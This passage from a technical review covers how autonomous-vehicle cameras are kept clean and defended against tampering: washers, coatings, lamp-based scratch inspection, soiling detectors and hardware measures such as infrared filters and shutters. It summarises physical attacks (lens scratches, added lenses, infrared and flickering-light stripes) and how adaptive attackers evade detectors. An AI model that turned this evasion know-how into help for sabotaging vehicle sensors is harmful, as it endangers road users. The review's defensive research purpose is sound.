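An air curtain, which blows a flat stream of air across the lens to deflect drops, worked less well than wipers by day. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, built one for less than 100 euros and tested it on one camera of a research vehicle in December rain. The software detected a pedestrian in 8.3% of frames without the air and 41.6% with it, compared with 100% in dry weather. Sabry and colleagues recorded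 each condition separately and for only 100 seconds, so changes in the rain may explain some of the difference.

Coatings can reduce how much water and dirt stays on the surface. On a water-repellent surface, drops bead up and roll off instead of spreading into puddles that bend the light. Lu, Zhao and Hellerman (2024), in *UV-durable self-cleaning coatings for autonomous driving*, coated half of a window in front of a camera and sprayed the window with simulated heavy rain. The picture's sharpness, 0.26 on their scale before the rain, fell by 0.04 on the coated side and by 0.21 on the bare side. After the rain stopped, sharpness was still 0.01 below its starting value on the coated side and 0.12 below on the bare side.

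The same coating also made insects easier to remove. Lu and colleagues fired crickets at coated and bare glass at motorway speed, let the remains dry and then blew air at them. Almost nothing remained on the coated glass, but enough stayed on the bare glass to blur part of the picture. The three researchers work for PPG, which makes the coating, and tested it only in the laboratory.

The coating's protection wears off. On glass, the coating had almost completely gone after 2,000 hours in a chamber that speeds up ageing with strong light, heat and moisture. On hard-coated polycarbonate, a tough plastic, it still repelled water after 3,000 hours. Chamber hours do not convert directly into months on the road, so fleet operators have to check their own covers. For this purpose, Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues (2022), in *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous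 Vehicle Sensors*, developed a test stand that dirties and cleans camera covers in repeatable cycles and measures the effect on the picture. Because dust applied by hand varies from one test to the next, *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (2026) uses an automatic dust machine.

### Practice at robotaxi operators

Robotaxis need automatic cleaning more than private cars do, because nobody on board has the job of wiping the lens. CleanTechnica's *New Waymo Driver* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that it had taken preventive measures for each sensor because its vehicles are outdoors "for long periods without manual intervention". According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the cleaning system includes heating elements and lets a car stay in service without pulling over. The company also said it was still refining how it keeps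 the fleet clean in freezing weather.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has built-in cleaning against raindrops, grime and ice, and Waymo (2026) says that LiDAR and radar take over where a camera's view is limited. The system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth generation, which leaves fewer lenses to wash but presumably makes each one more important. Waymo gives no figures for how often the cleaning fails, how much dirt it removes or how often staff inspect the covers.

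Tesla relies on cameras alone for automated driving, which makes a dirty lens a bigger problem. IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab侧视摄像头配备喷淋清洗装置，解决自动驾驶大痛点* (2026) describes a photograph of a test version of the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel, that shows washers built into the side camera housings. The Chinese technology site adds that Tesla has fitted such washers to its Model Y test robotaxis, but that Teslas sold to the public generally have none at the sides and rear, so owners usually have to stop and wipe those lenses by hand.

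These accounts concern weather and dirt. Neither company describes checking its cameras for deliberate damage, though it might not want to publish such checks.

### What washing leaves behind

Jets and wipers are designed to remove loose or softened dirt. The published tests used dust, droppings and insects, not adhesive film, so an operator shouldn't count on a jet to remove a sticker. An added lens also has to be removed by hand, which is easy once someone has seen it, so a person or a separate camera should look at the front optic itself.

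Washing cannot repair a scratch, a worn coating or a fault behind the cover. Moisture, for example, can condense inside a camera module, which may still look clean from outside. *Optical–Structural Optimization for Condensation Suppression in Automotive Camera Modules* (2025) treats condensation as a problem for the module's design.

Washing might even add scratches. Son and colleagues' test dusts contain silica and aluminium oxide, both much harder than plastic, and a wiper or cloth can drag the grains across a cover. The cleaning studies do not establish how often this happens. Son and colleagues measured the remaining dirt but not the condition of the window, and Lu and colleagues' ageing chamber did not rub the surface. Until someone measures the scratching, the cautious approach is to rinse before wiping and never to wipe a dusty cover dry. An operator could check for scratching in its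 own fleet by washing a spare cover several hundred times and examining it before and after.

Accidental scratches also shift distance estimates, though usually by less than deliberate ones. If washing scratches the covers, frequent cleaning would gradually cause the damage that inspection is meant to find. It would also make a deliberate scratch harder to spot among the wear.

### Looking for scratches with a small lamp

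Workshops often have large, even lights, which are poor at revealing this kind of damage. Suppose a scratch scatters 1% of the light passing through the cover. If the camera faces an evenly lit white wall, each pixel loses 1% of its light to other pixels and gains about as much from them, so the picture hardly changes.

Now suppose the camera faces a dark room with one small lamp instead of the wall. The lamp's image covers 10 pixels, each 10,000 times as bright as the background. If the scratch spreads 1% of that light evenly along a streak of 1,000 pixels, each pixel in the streak gains as much light as it already received from the background, so its brightness doubles. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a camera can pass a test in diffuse light and still produce a streak when a headlamp comes into view.

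The lamp's position also affects how visible a scratch is. In the optical model of He and colleagues, the streak is strongest when the image of the light source lies close to the line of the scratch, and fades as the source moves away. A single fixed lamp would therefore miss many scratches. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path, but leave its design to future work.

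The following inspection is an inference from this optics. It has not been tested as a defence.

1. Fit a new cover, park the vehicle at a marked spot in a dark room and fix the camera's exposure, so that it cannot adjust to the lamp.
2. Move a small lamp through a set of positions across the camera's whole view. Save a picture at each position as the reference for that camera and cover.
3. At later inspections, wash and dry the cover and repeat the pictures with the same positions, lamp and exposure. Drying is necessary because water can fill a scratch and partly hide it.
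4. Subtract each reference from the new picture. Ignore the area immediately around the lamp, and look for long bright marks that change as the lamp moves.
5. If a mark appears, wash again and repeat. If it remains, change the cover and take the pictures once more.

Step 5 also helps locate the fault. If a mark disappears after washing, it was dirt. If it disappears only when the cover is replaced, the old cover was damaged. If it remains with a new cover, the fault is in the lens or behind it, and the whole camera needs attention.

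The lamp has to be bright enough to produce a streak but not so bright that it floods the picture, as main beams did in the trials by He and colleagues. The reference has to come from the same camera in the same place, because even a clean lens produces some flare, and the shape of the flare depends on the angle of the light. Comparing neighbouring cameras is not enough, since two cameras with clean covers disagreed by several per cent at night in those trials.

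Work by Son and colleagues gives some practical support for the lighting, though not for the whole inspection. They shone an external lamp at their LiDAR window to make the remaining dirt stand out in photographs taken from outside, then used software to measure the dirty area. A depot would have the harder task of looking through the cover for scratches.

Before using the inspection, an operator would have to measure its false-alarm rate on undamaged covers. A fleet of 500 cars with 10 cameras each has 5,000 covers, so a weekly inspection with a 1% false-alarm rate would send about 50 good covers a week for a second look. That is probably manageable, because a second look takes minutes and doesn't stop a car in traffic. But an adaptive attacker could try to make a scratch that produces a streak only when light comes from between the lamp positions. The positions should therefore be close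 together and vary from one inspection to the next, and the operator would need reference pictures for all of them.

### Replaceable covers, seals and records

A separate cover in front of the lens makes lens care cheaper, because staff can replace a scratched piece of plastic or glass instead of the camera. They also don't need to decide whether the damage was deliberate before replacing it. Glass is harder to scratch than polycarbonate, but the coating that Lu and colleagues tested lasted much longer on polycarbonate. A scratch in either material can produce streaks.

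Replacing a cover is also risky, because a supplier or a dishonest mechanic could provide one with a hidden defect. The new cover should pass the lamp inspection before the car goes back into service. If the new cover bends light differently from the old one, the camera may also need recalibrating.

A seal across the joint between cover and housing would show that someone had opened the housing, perhaps to put a film or lens behind the cover. It would not reveal a scratch on the outside of the cover, which an attacker can make without touching the seal. Seals can break in ordinary use. Attackers can also copy them, but a serial number on each seal and a photograph of it in the maintenance record would make a substitute easier to notice. The case for seals on vehicle cameras rests on this reasoning rather than on measured results.

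Operators should keep removed covers for a while. A single scratched cover looks like wear, but similar scratches on several covers would be a reason to investigate if the covers came from the same camera position on cars that had parked in the same street or visited the same workshop. If a car's distance estimate is later found to have been wrong, an investigator can put the old cover back in front of a camera and check whether a lamp produces a streak in the part of the image where the error occurred.

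## Detecting trouble from one camera's own images

Between inspections, a vehicle needs a way to tell whether its cameras still produce usable images. Degradation detection can work from the images themselves, so it needs no extra hardware and can run continuously. Most research covers dirt, because dirt is common and a lens washer needs a signal to switch it on. Research on deliberate interference is newer and has had worse results so far.

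### From tiles to a decision

A soiling detector usually works in three steps:

1. It divides the picture into a grid of equal tiles.
2. A neural network estimates how much of each tile is clean and how much has something transparent, semi-transparent or opaque in front of it.
3. Control software compares the estimates with thresholds and picks a response.

Uřičář and colleagues list three possible responses to a dirty lens in their 2019 paper on SoilingNet, Valeo's dirt detector. The vehicle can wash the lens, it can lower its confidence in the functions that use the picture or switch them off, or it can try to restore the picture with software suited to that kind of dirt. The detector has to locate the dirt as well as notice it, because switching everything off at the first speck would waste a camera that still works over most of its view.

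Switching off only the dirty part of the picture can work for many older vision algorithms, which use small neighbourhoods of pixels and can keep running in the clean tiles. It is harder with a neural network, which combines information from across the picture, so a smear on the left may affect what it detects on the right. Uřičář and colleagues knew of no research on how networks behave when only part of the picture is soiled.

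SoilingNet missed very little dirt but raised many false alarms. With tiles 64 pixels wide, it flagged between 98.9% and 99.9% of the soiled tiles, depending on the camera. But only 59% of the tiles it flagged on the front camera were soiled, and only 71% on the best camera. One cause was motion blur at high speed, which the network often misclassified as transparent soiling.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that estimates coverage, the fraction of a tile's pixels in each of four classes. Earlier versions labelled each tile only with its dominant class. The paper gives the example of a tile that scores 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. A system that keeps only the top score records this tile as clean and doesn't wash the lens, although the other three scores add up to 53%. The network's typical error was about ten percentage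 points of the tile's area. The part that estimates coverage is about ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel, which matters on a car's low-power computer.

Das and colleagues also tested the single-label method on pictures divided into 4 × 4 tiles. The table shows how the network labelled tiles of each kind.

| True condition | Labelled clean | Labelled transparent | Labelled semi-transparent | Labelled opaque |
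|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The network was much better at detecting dirt than at classifying it. From the underlying counts, it labelled only 0.8% of soiled tiles as clean. It also labelled 9% of clean tiles as soiled, an average of 1.4 false alarms per clean picture on a 16-tile grid. A car that washed its lens whenever one tile looked dirty would quickly run out of washer fluid, so the control software has to wait until the network detects dirt in several tiles or several frames. Some errors would persist even then. Das and colleagues found that the network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt, and clouds can fill the top of the picture for an entire journey.

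### Faults in the training pictures

Valeo published 5,000 of its soiling pictures in the WoodScape dataset, and other researchers now use them to train and compare detectors. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) examined these pictures in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* and found two problems.

One problem is leakage between training and testing. The camera recorded the pictures in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training and test sets. A network can then score well by memorizing a particular smear on a particular street. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together, with 4,503 pictures for training and 497 for testing.

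They examined only the public images, so the leak doesn't prove that Valeo's own results are too high. But the earlier work may have had the same problem. Das and colleagues took every fifteenth frame from short videos, so neighbouring images were half a second apart. Their scores fell when they artificially varied the training images, which normally helps a network cope with new scenes. They suspected that the data had too little variety and that the network was memorising it.

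The dataset also has labeling problems. Beránek and colleagues counted 685 pictures with plainly wrong labels, such as an outline that stops partway across the dirt. Another 519 had ambiguous labels, and about 1,375 had labels inconsistent with those of similar scenes, mostly because annotators disagreed about what counts as transparent or semi-transparent. If these groups don't overlap, they make up just over half of the dataset.

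Beránek and colleagues propose sharper definitions to reduce the confusion. Soiling is transparent if it changes colours or blurs objects but leaves lines intact, semi-transparent if it distorts lines while objects remain recognisable, and opaque if nothing behind it is visible.

They then trained nine networks to label every pixel. Accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 94.0%, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They present this as an advantage for pixel labels, but warn that the results are not directly comparable because Valeo used a much larger private dataset. The comparison is probably weaker still, because TiledSoilingNet appears to label sixteenths of a picture, which is a different task from labelling single pixels. Beránek and colleagues describe its tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues describe a grid of 4 × 4 tiles. The 87.4% matches a results table that covers about 187,000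 tiles, and three pictures of 1280 × 800 pixels would contain more tiles than that if each tile were 4 × 4 pixels.

Removing faulty pictures from the training set made little difference to accuracy until the strictest selection, which kept only about a third of the labelled pixels and made most networks clearly worse. But Beránek and colleagues left the test set uncleaned to keep the comparison fair, so a network that learned better definitions might have scored lower because its output didn't match bad labels.

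### Stickers, added lenses and scratches

A detector can only learn from the kinds of soiling in its training pictures, so its accuracy depends heavily on their variety, even for ordinary mud. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team collected such pictures. They put a random pattern of dirt on the lens, mostly mud, dust, water or detergent foam, then drivers took the car out for a while before the process was repeated. Because this is slow, the team also used a neural network to add artificial dirt to clean pictures. Adding 8,000 of these to 8,000 real ones raised accuracy on real dirt from 74% to 92%.

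None of these soiling studies tested a detector on a sticker, an added lens or a scratch, so how a detector trained on images of muddy lenses would respond to them must be inferred from the optics.

A sticker with a few faint spots is the most like dirt. It tints part of the picture and leaves lines intact, so it would count as transparent soiling under the definitions of Beránek and colleagues. A detector might flag it, or might miss it if the spots are fainter than anything in the training data. If the detector did flag it, the car would wash the lens, but the spots would remain. An alarm that persists after two washes should therefore send the vehicle for inspection.

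A detector could also exploit the fact that faint spots never move. *Let's Get Dirty* points out that soiling tends to stay in the same place in the picture while the scene changes. As a made-up example, suppose a spot darkens its part of the picture by 2%, while the brightness of a pixel there varies by 20% from one scene to the next. The spot can't be detected in a single frame, but averaging N unrelated frames reduces the variation by a factor of √N, so 10,000 frames bring it down to 0.2%, a tenth of the spot's effect. At one frame per second, this takes just under three hours of driving. The software would have to compare the average with one from when the optic was clean, because even a clean optic gives an uneven average, with the sky nearly always brighter than the road. Nobody appears to have tried this on an adversarial sticker.

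An added lens is harder to detect. The part of the image it covers may show no dirt, only objects of the wrong size, so it would count as clean under any of the definitions above. Blur might reveal the lens, or its rim might if it is in the camera's view.

A scratch is even harder to detect, because it shows only when a bright light is in view, and averaging images won't reveal a streak that moves with the light. Sun glare already triggers false alarms in soiling detectors, and the natural remedy is to train them on many images of glare labelled as clean. But a detector that has learned to ignore glare will probably ignore the streak from a scratch too.

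### Learning only from normal pictures

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) describes an anomaly detector that needs no attack pictures, which are scarce, because it learned only from normal driving. It has two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher turns a picture into a set of features, and the student learns to produce the same features from normal pictures. The student's output differs from the teacher's on an unfamiliar picture, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score.

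The average score was 0.00 for normal pictures and 0.38 for attacked ones. The detector found over 95% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. These results are good, but the test was easy. It used the driving simulator CARLA, where software turned 80% of the pixels black or white at random, a change that anyone looking at the picture would notice.

A fine streak would be harder to detect because the detector shrinks each picture from 800 × 600 pixels to 128 × 128, which would make a streak three pixels wide narrower than a pixel. At the simulated camera's ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 30 false alarms a minute. Snow, tunnels and new cities are a normal part of real driving, but they look anomalous to a detector that hasn't learned from them.

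Detection also did not eliminate driving errors. The same experiments included a filter for this type of noise, but attacks on the colour and depth cameras still caused 30–45% drift from the intended path.

### Looking for blur

Adding a lens in front of a fixed-focus camera tends to blur part of the image. Zhou and colleagues accept that this blur could defeat LensAttack, their added-lens attack. They propose that a vehicle that detects it should raise an alarm, stop operating and ask the driver to check the camera.

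The simplest of three published methods for finding blur uses the Laplacian, a calculation that compares each pixel with its neighbours. Along a single row, it adds the brightness of a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own. If brightness jumps from 50 to 150 at a sharp edge, the result is 100 on one side of the edge, −100 on the other and zero elsewhere. If blur spreads the same jump over five equal steps of 20, the largest results are only 20 and −20, and the variance of all the results, which measures how widely they are scattered, falls by a factor of 25. A low variance therefore suggests blur. Calculating it separately for each part of the picture shows where the blur is.

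Zhou and colleagues did not test any of the three methods on their attack pictures. Their results suggest that blur detection would catch some versions of the attack and miss others, because the blur ranged from slight to severe depending on the lens and its position. An adaptive attacker would choose a set-up with slight blur, but the position that reduced the blur also reduced the change in distance.

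The false-alarm rate is also unknown. Fog, raindrops, motion and a plain concrete wall all lower the variance. A vehicle could rule out motion blur by repeating the measurement whenever it stops, since an added lens would still blur the picture. It could also look for a sharp, stationary boundary between blurred and clear areas of the image, which fog doesn't produce. Both checks are suggestions, with no measurements to support them.

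Zhou and colleagues also mention an alternative for future research, a depth model that recognises the altered area, sharpens it and scales it back to the right size. A vehicle could then keep driving with the lens in place. The model would have to work out the scale correctly, which would mean it had already detected something in front of the camera.

### Removing the streak or learning to ignore it

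Against SLASH, their scratch attack, He and colleagues tested three defences that work on the image: removing the flare, general image enhancement, and training the depth model on scratched images. They used the nuScenes recordings and md4all, one of the three depth models in their main experiments. The table gives the results at night for scratches meant to make a vehicle look farther away.

| Defence | Remaining shift | Side effect |
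|---|---|---|
| None | +23.0% | |
| Flare removal with Flare7K++ | +21.5% | Leaves part of the streak; slow |
| Flare removal with MFDNet | +19.6% | Suppresses real headlights and lamps |
| Brightening with Zero-DCE | +22.6% | None reported |
| Brightening with Retinexformer | +15.9% | Moves estimates 7.8% farther without any scratch |
| Noise reduction with NAFNet | +22.2% | None reported |
| Contrast enhancement with CLAHE | +16.9% | Strengthens the opposite attack |
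| Training on scratched pictures | +20.2% | Larger night-time error without a scratch |

Flare removal worked much better by day, when only about 30–45% of the shift remained, than at night, when it hardly helped. A streak from a scratch and the glow of a real headlamp are both bright smears around a lamp, so a network that removes one is liable to remove the other. MFDNet suppressed a vehicle's headlights and a nearby lamp, and made the vehicle itself less distinct. This could be worse than the original error for a system that has to notice oncoming cars in the dark.

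Processing time is another obstacle. On a powerful graphics processor, md4all took 14.6 milliseconds per picture. MFDNet raised the total to about 50 milliseconds, or 20 pictures per second, and Flare7K++ raised it to about 170 milliseconds, or 6 pictures per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.4 metres in 170 milliseconds.

General enhancement is attractive because some vehicles may use it anyway to improve dark pictures. Two of the four methods seem to reduce the scratch's shift by a fair amount, but one of them, Retinexformer, adds about as much error as it removes. Without any processing, md4all's own night-time error of 13.9% and the scratch's 23.0 percentage points add up to 36.9%. With Retinexformer, the scratch adds only 15.9 points, but the enhancement itself adds 7.8, which brings the total to 37.6%. In both cases, a vehicle 20 metres away would appear to be about 27.5 metres away.

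CLAHE (contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization) increases local contrast, and a streak is a high-contrast mark. CLAHE reduced the effect of the scratch that made vehicles look farther away but increased the effect of the one that made them look nearer, from −32.4% to −37.8%. A defender can't know in advance which kind of scratch is on the lens.

The third approach, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked examples so that it learns to cope with them. He and colleagues trained md4all further on pictures, half of which had simulated scratches. They then designed new scratches against the retrained model, as an adaptive attacker would. By day these scratches shifted estimated distances by −13.5% and +11.4%, compared with −15.7% and +11.5% before the training. At night the shift towards the camera grew slightly, from −32.4% to −33.5%. The model's error at night without any scratch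 also rose, from 13.9% to 19.8%. Adding the error and the shift gives 40.0% for the "farther" attack, which is worse than with no defence.

Updating the depth model weakens a scratch already on the camera cover, which can't be redesigned to suit the new model, but doesn't make it safe. Some evidence comes from He and colleagues, who applied scratches designed for one model to another and found that most of the effect often survived. At night, scratches designed for md4all shifted MonoDepth2's estimates by 19.1%, compared with 28.9% for scratches designed for MonoDepth2 itself. Scratches designed for depth models also made object detectors lose between 13% and 52% of the target vehicles.

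He and colleagues did not report how well the retrained model performs on an old scratch or on accidental ones. It might do better on these, and accidental scratches are far more common. If so, that would be a reason to train on scratched images even though an adaptive attacker can get around this defense, provided the loss of accuracy at night can be fixed.

Flare removal might also be more useful for raising an alarm than for repairing the picture. The vehicle could estimate each distance with and without flare removal, and treat the camera as unreliable if the two estimates keep differing. By day, removing 55–70% of an 11.5% shift would change the estimated distance to a car 20 metres away by 1.3 to 1.6 metres. At night, the change would be only 0.3 to 0.7 metres, probably too little to stand out. This use is untested, and it would have the same problem with real lamps.

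### Does it move like a person?

Other checks examine the perception software's output over several frames rather than the pixels themselves. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, presented by Man, Muller and colleagues at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, describes one called PercepGuard. It targets attacks that change an object's label, for example by making the car ahead register as a pedestrian so that the vehicle behind brakes hard on a motorway.

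Perception software draws a box around each object, labels it and follows it from frame to frame. PercepGuard uses only the boxes, each described by the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps, predicts what kind of object would move that way. If the prediction differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

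A sequence of frames can clarify what is ambiguous in a single frame. An object labelled "person" in the middle of the picture could be someone crossing while the vehicle waits. If it stays there while the vehicle drives at 40 mph, it is almost certainly a mislabelled car.

An adaptive attacker can try to change the label and also make the boxes tall and narrow, like those around pedestrians. Man and colleagues therefore built a second version that also uses the vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed. The table shows how many successful label changes each version caught.

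| Setting | Attack | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving videos, boxes only | Patch, attacker unaware of the check | 99.6–100% |
| Real driving videos, boxes only | Patch, adaptive attacker | 85.7–98.7% |
| Real driving videos, boxes only | Over half the picture altered, adaptive attacker | 42.4% |
| Simulated driving, with speeds | Patch, adaptive attacker | 99.4% |
| Simulated driving, with speeds | Over half the picture altered, adaptive attacker | 96.9% |
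| Simulated driving, with speeds | Patch, with LiDAR also falsified | 97.9% |
| Simulated driving, with speeds | Patch, with speed sensor also falsified | 85.3% |
| Simulated driving, with speeds | Patch, with both also falsified | 72.7% |

The 42.4% figure is the most relevant to interference with the camera. Unlike a patch on the back of a car, which can alter only the pixels it covers, something on the lens can alter any part of the picture. An attacker with that much freedom got past the basic version more than half the time. Adding the speeds seems to close most of the gap, although the evidence comes from a simulator. The vehicle's own speed contributed more than the object's relative speed, which the network can partly infer from how fast a box grows.

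The false-alarm rate, measured per tracked object rather than per frame, was 5% on real videos and 8% in the simulator. On a busy street with 20 objects in view, a 5% rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. Man and colleagues recommend using the check to warn the planning software, but never to make it ignore an object. This is sensible because a flagged object might be a real pedestrian who moves unusually.

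They also say that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, are enough for a decision. But the test videos ran at only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. It is still unclear whether a sixth of a second shows enough movement to tell a person from a car.

In road tests, Man and colleagues drove behind a truck with a dashboard camera and displayed images on the truck, using either a monitor mounted on its back or a projector inside the following vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 successful attacks. Both misses happened at 2 mph, a speed at which a truck does move like a pedestrian. The camera worked properly throughout and recorded a picture of a person that really was on the truck, so the tests are evidence about altered scenes. They apply to a sticker on the lens or a projector aimed into it only if a wrong label is equally detectable whatever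 caused it, which is plausible because PercepGuard never uses the pixels.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds more clues by placing all objects in a three-dimensional model and considering each one's size, texture, behaviour (such as turning right) and relation to other objects (such as following the car ahead). The system combines these in a graph, with objects as points and relations as links, and looks for the set of labels that fits best as a whole, so it can suggest the correct label as well as reject the wrong one. Yu and colleagues report over 99% detection and 98% correct replacement labels on two public driving datasets and simulated data. Results were similar in 8.6 hours of driving a Tesla Model 3, apart from a slight drop when objects blocked each other. The attacks they illustrate use a monitor, projected light and a paper patch, so these too alter the scene.

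Yu and colleagues say that their system also withstands adaptive attacks. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence by some of the PercepGuard researchers, which checks an object's label against its component parts. The paper reports that an adaptive attacker needs changes 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on object tracking. Stronger changes are easier to notice, though something on the lens only has to escape an inspector's notice.

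*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports tests of a defence for vehicle vision in simulation and in the physical world. Its published code covers nine attacks, including SLAP, in which a projector shines a pattern onto an object such as a stop sign, again changing the scene rather than the camera.

Checks on labels miss two kinds of failure. They can't detect that an object has vanished, as Man and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no box to check. This can happen when a camera is blinded or a scratch makes the detector lose a car. Label checks also don't test distance. Under SLASH or LensAttack, a car is usually still labelled as a car and its box moves as a car's box should, but the estimated distance is wrong by several metres.

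### Checking distances over time

The same idea could be extended to distance. Because an object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, its heights h₁ and h₂ in two frames give the ratio of its distances z₁ and z₂:

z₂ / z₁ = h₁ / h₂.

The vehicle can use this without knowing the object's real height or the camera's focal length. If a car's bounding box grows from 50 to 75 pixels tall, its distance must have fallen by a third, whatever the depth model estimates.

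In the strongest daytime result of He and colleagues, the scratch made a car about 20 metres away appear to be about 26 metres away, but the effect was weak beyond 30 metres. If the estimate is still correct at 30 metres, then as the car approaches to 20 metres, its bounding box becomes 50% taller while the estimated distance falls only to 26 metres. Even if each box height is wrong by two pixels, the change in height implies a distance between 18.7 and 21.4 metres, so an estimate of 26 would stand out clearly.

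He and colleagues did not test such a check, and it has obvious gaps. It detects only changes in the error, so if the scratch causes the same percentage error from the moment the car comes into view, both sides of the equation still agree. The streak might also distort the box. And if the car keeps a constant distance ahead, the box doesn't grow, so there is no growth to compare.

An added lens exploits the first gap, because it multiplies every distance it affects by roughly the same factor. But it also multiplies the apparent speed. If a lens makes everything look 11% farther away, the estimated distance to a parked car would shrink at 55.5 km/h as the vehicle drives towards it at 50 km/h. Comparing that with the speed measured at the wheels would expose the lens, provided the software knows which objects are stationary. One parked car might not be enough, since depth models make errors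 of this size anyway, but averaging over hundreds of parked cars and signposts would reduce the random errors and leave the lens's 11%. It would also leave any constant bias in the depth model, so the software should compare the result with the same camera's earlier record.

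## Hardening the camera with filters, shutters and shielding

Hardware can keep unwanted light, sound or radio waves away from the part of the camera they disturb, whereas software can only examine a picture after interference has altered it. Each hardware measure blocks one physical route, so a well-protected camera needs several. None of the measures in the table repairs a scratched cover or removes a sticker.

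| Measure | What it works against | Main cost | Evidence against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Invisible light | Weaker night vision | Stopped one attack completely |
| Global shutter | Stripes from flickering light | Dearer sensor | Proposal only |
| Shuffled row order | Stripes from flickering light | New sensor design | Simulation only |
| Longer exposure | Stripes from flickering light | Motion blur | Laboratory measurements |
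| Limits on automatic exposure | Dark areas vanishing beside a bright light | Larger overexposed areas | No known measurements |
| Sound damping | False motion readings in the stabiliser | Space and weight | Proposal only |
| Metal shielding | Radio interference in cables and circuits | Weight and price | Researchers have disturbed shielded equipment |

### Infrared filters

People see almost nothing beyond a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but silicon sensors respond up to about 1,000. An infrared cutoff filter passes visible light and blocks the longer wavelengths. Ordinary cameras usually have one, but some vehicle cameras don't, because infrared helps them at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) exploited the missing filter by reflecting an infrared laser off traffic signs. The weakness is in the camera, since a person looking at the same sign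 sees nothing wrong.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against a similar attack. They put a spinning strip of infrared lamps, which looks transparent to passers-by, in front of a traffic sign and filmed it with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Two sign classifiers got every picture wrong without the filter and every picture right with it, with an average confidence of about 93% when the filter was on. Because only the filter changed, the result is unusually clear, though it covers just one kind of low-power lamp.

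No filter completely blocks the signals it is designed to stop, so a strong enough signal gets through. Xiao and colleagues list this imperfect cutoff among the basic weaknesses of sensors. If a filter lets through 0.1% of infrared light, an attacker needs 1,000 times as much light for the same effect. That rules out small lamps, but perhaps not a laser aimed straight into the lens.

A filter also has to pass the light that the camera needs, so an infrared filter does not stop an attack that uses visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a second display with visible colours, and its blue, cyan and magenta circles made a stop sign unreadable to the software in every test picture from 5 to 20 metres. Red, green and yellow circles worked less well. This version is riskier for the attacker because people can see it.

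Blocking infrared worsens the camera's vision in the dark. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) mentions that infrared also helps cameras find lane markings. Many security cameras move the filter aside at night for better vision. A vehicle camera that did the same at dusk would be exposed just when the spinning display becomes practical, because that attack works only when the camera's exposure is long enough to capture a whole turn, which normally means dim light. Signs can instead be covered with infrared-absorbing films, but in the 2025 tests these made a speed-limit sign much harder to recognise in natural light.

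Where a filter isn't possible, software may still detect the infrared. On the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, an overexposed infrared patch has a magenta fringe, where strong red and blue values outnumber strong green ones. Their detector caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked pictures, depending on the set-up, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless ones. The harmless pictures came from the same test scenes, so the false-alarm rate among brake lights and sunsets is unknown. The fringe also differs between sensor models. Sato and colleagues report that their detector, based on the physics of laser reflections, catches 96% of attacks.

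### Shutters and row timing

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes GhostStripe, an attack that exploits a camera's rolling shutter. A lamp shining on a traffic sign flickers too fast for people to notice, but the camera records coloured bands across the sign. A flickering laser aimed into the lens can likewise put a coloured stripe across a traffic light in the image.

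The most direct remedy is a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, so flicker changes the brightness or tint of the whole picture instead of leaving stripes. But each pixel has to store its charge until its row is read, and the extra circuitry takes up space and raises the price. Guo and colleagues suggest this change but did not test it. A global shutter would not reduce steady glare, ghost images or blinding.

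Another proposal keeps the rolling shutter but changes the order in which the sensor reads the rows. In a simulation, a random order scattered an injected stripe over the whole picture. However, it would probably also give moving objects ragged edges. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read a picture and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car crossing 10 metres ahead at 50 km/h moves 28 pixels in that time, so two neighbouring rows could show the car up to 28 pixels apart.

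Keeping the rows in their normal order but starting from a random one would avoid most of this. A stripe that covers a tenth of the rows would have about a one in ten chance of covering a particular point in any frame, and about a one in a thousand chance of covering it in three successive frames. A wider stripe improves the attacker's odds but disturbs more of the picture. Nobody appears to have built either version into a vehicle camera and tested it against an attack.

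Using a longer exposure needs no new sensor, and Guo and colleagues measured its effect. Suppose a sign fills 100 rows and each row starts 15 microseconds after the one above, so the last starts 1.5 milliseconds after the first. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the first row finishes before the last one starts, so they share no light. With a 4-millisecond exposure, they share 62.5% of their exposure time, so the colours blend.

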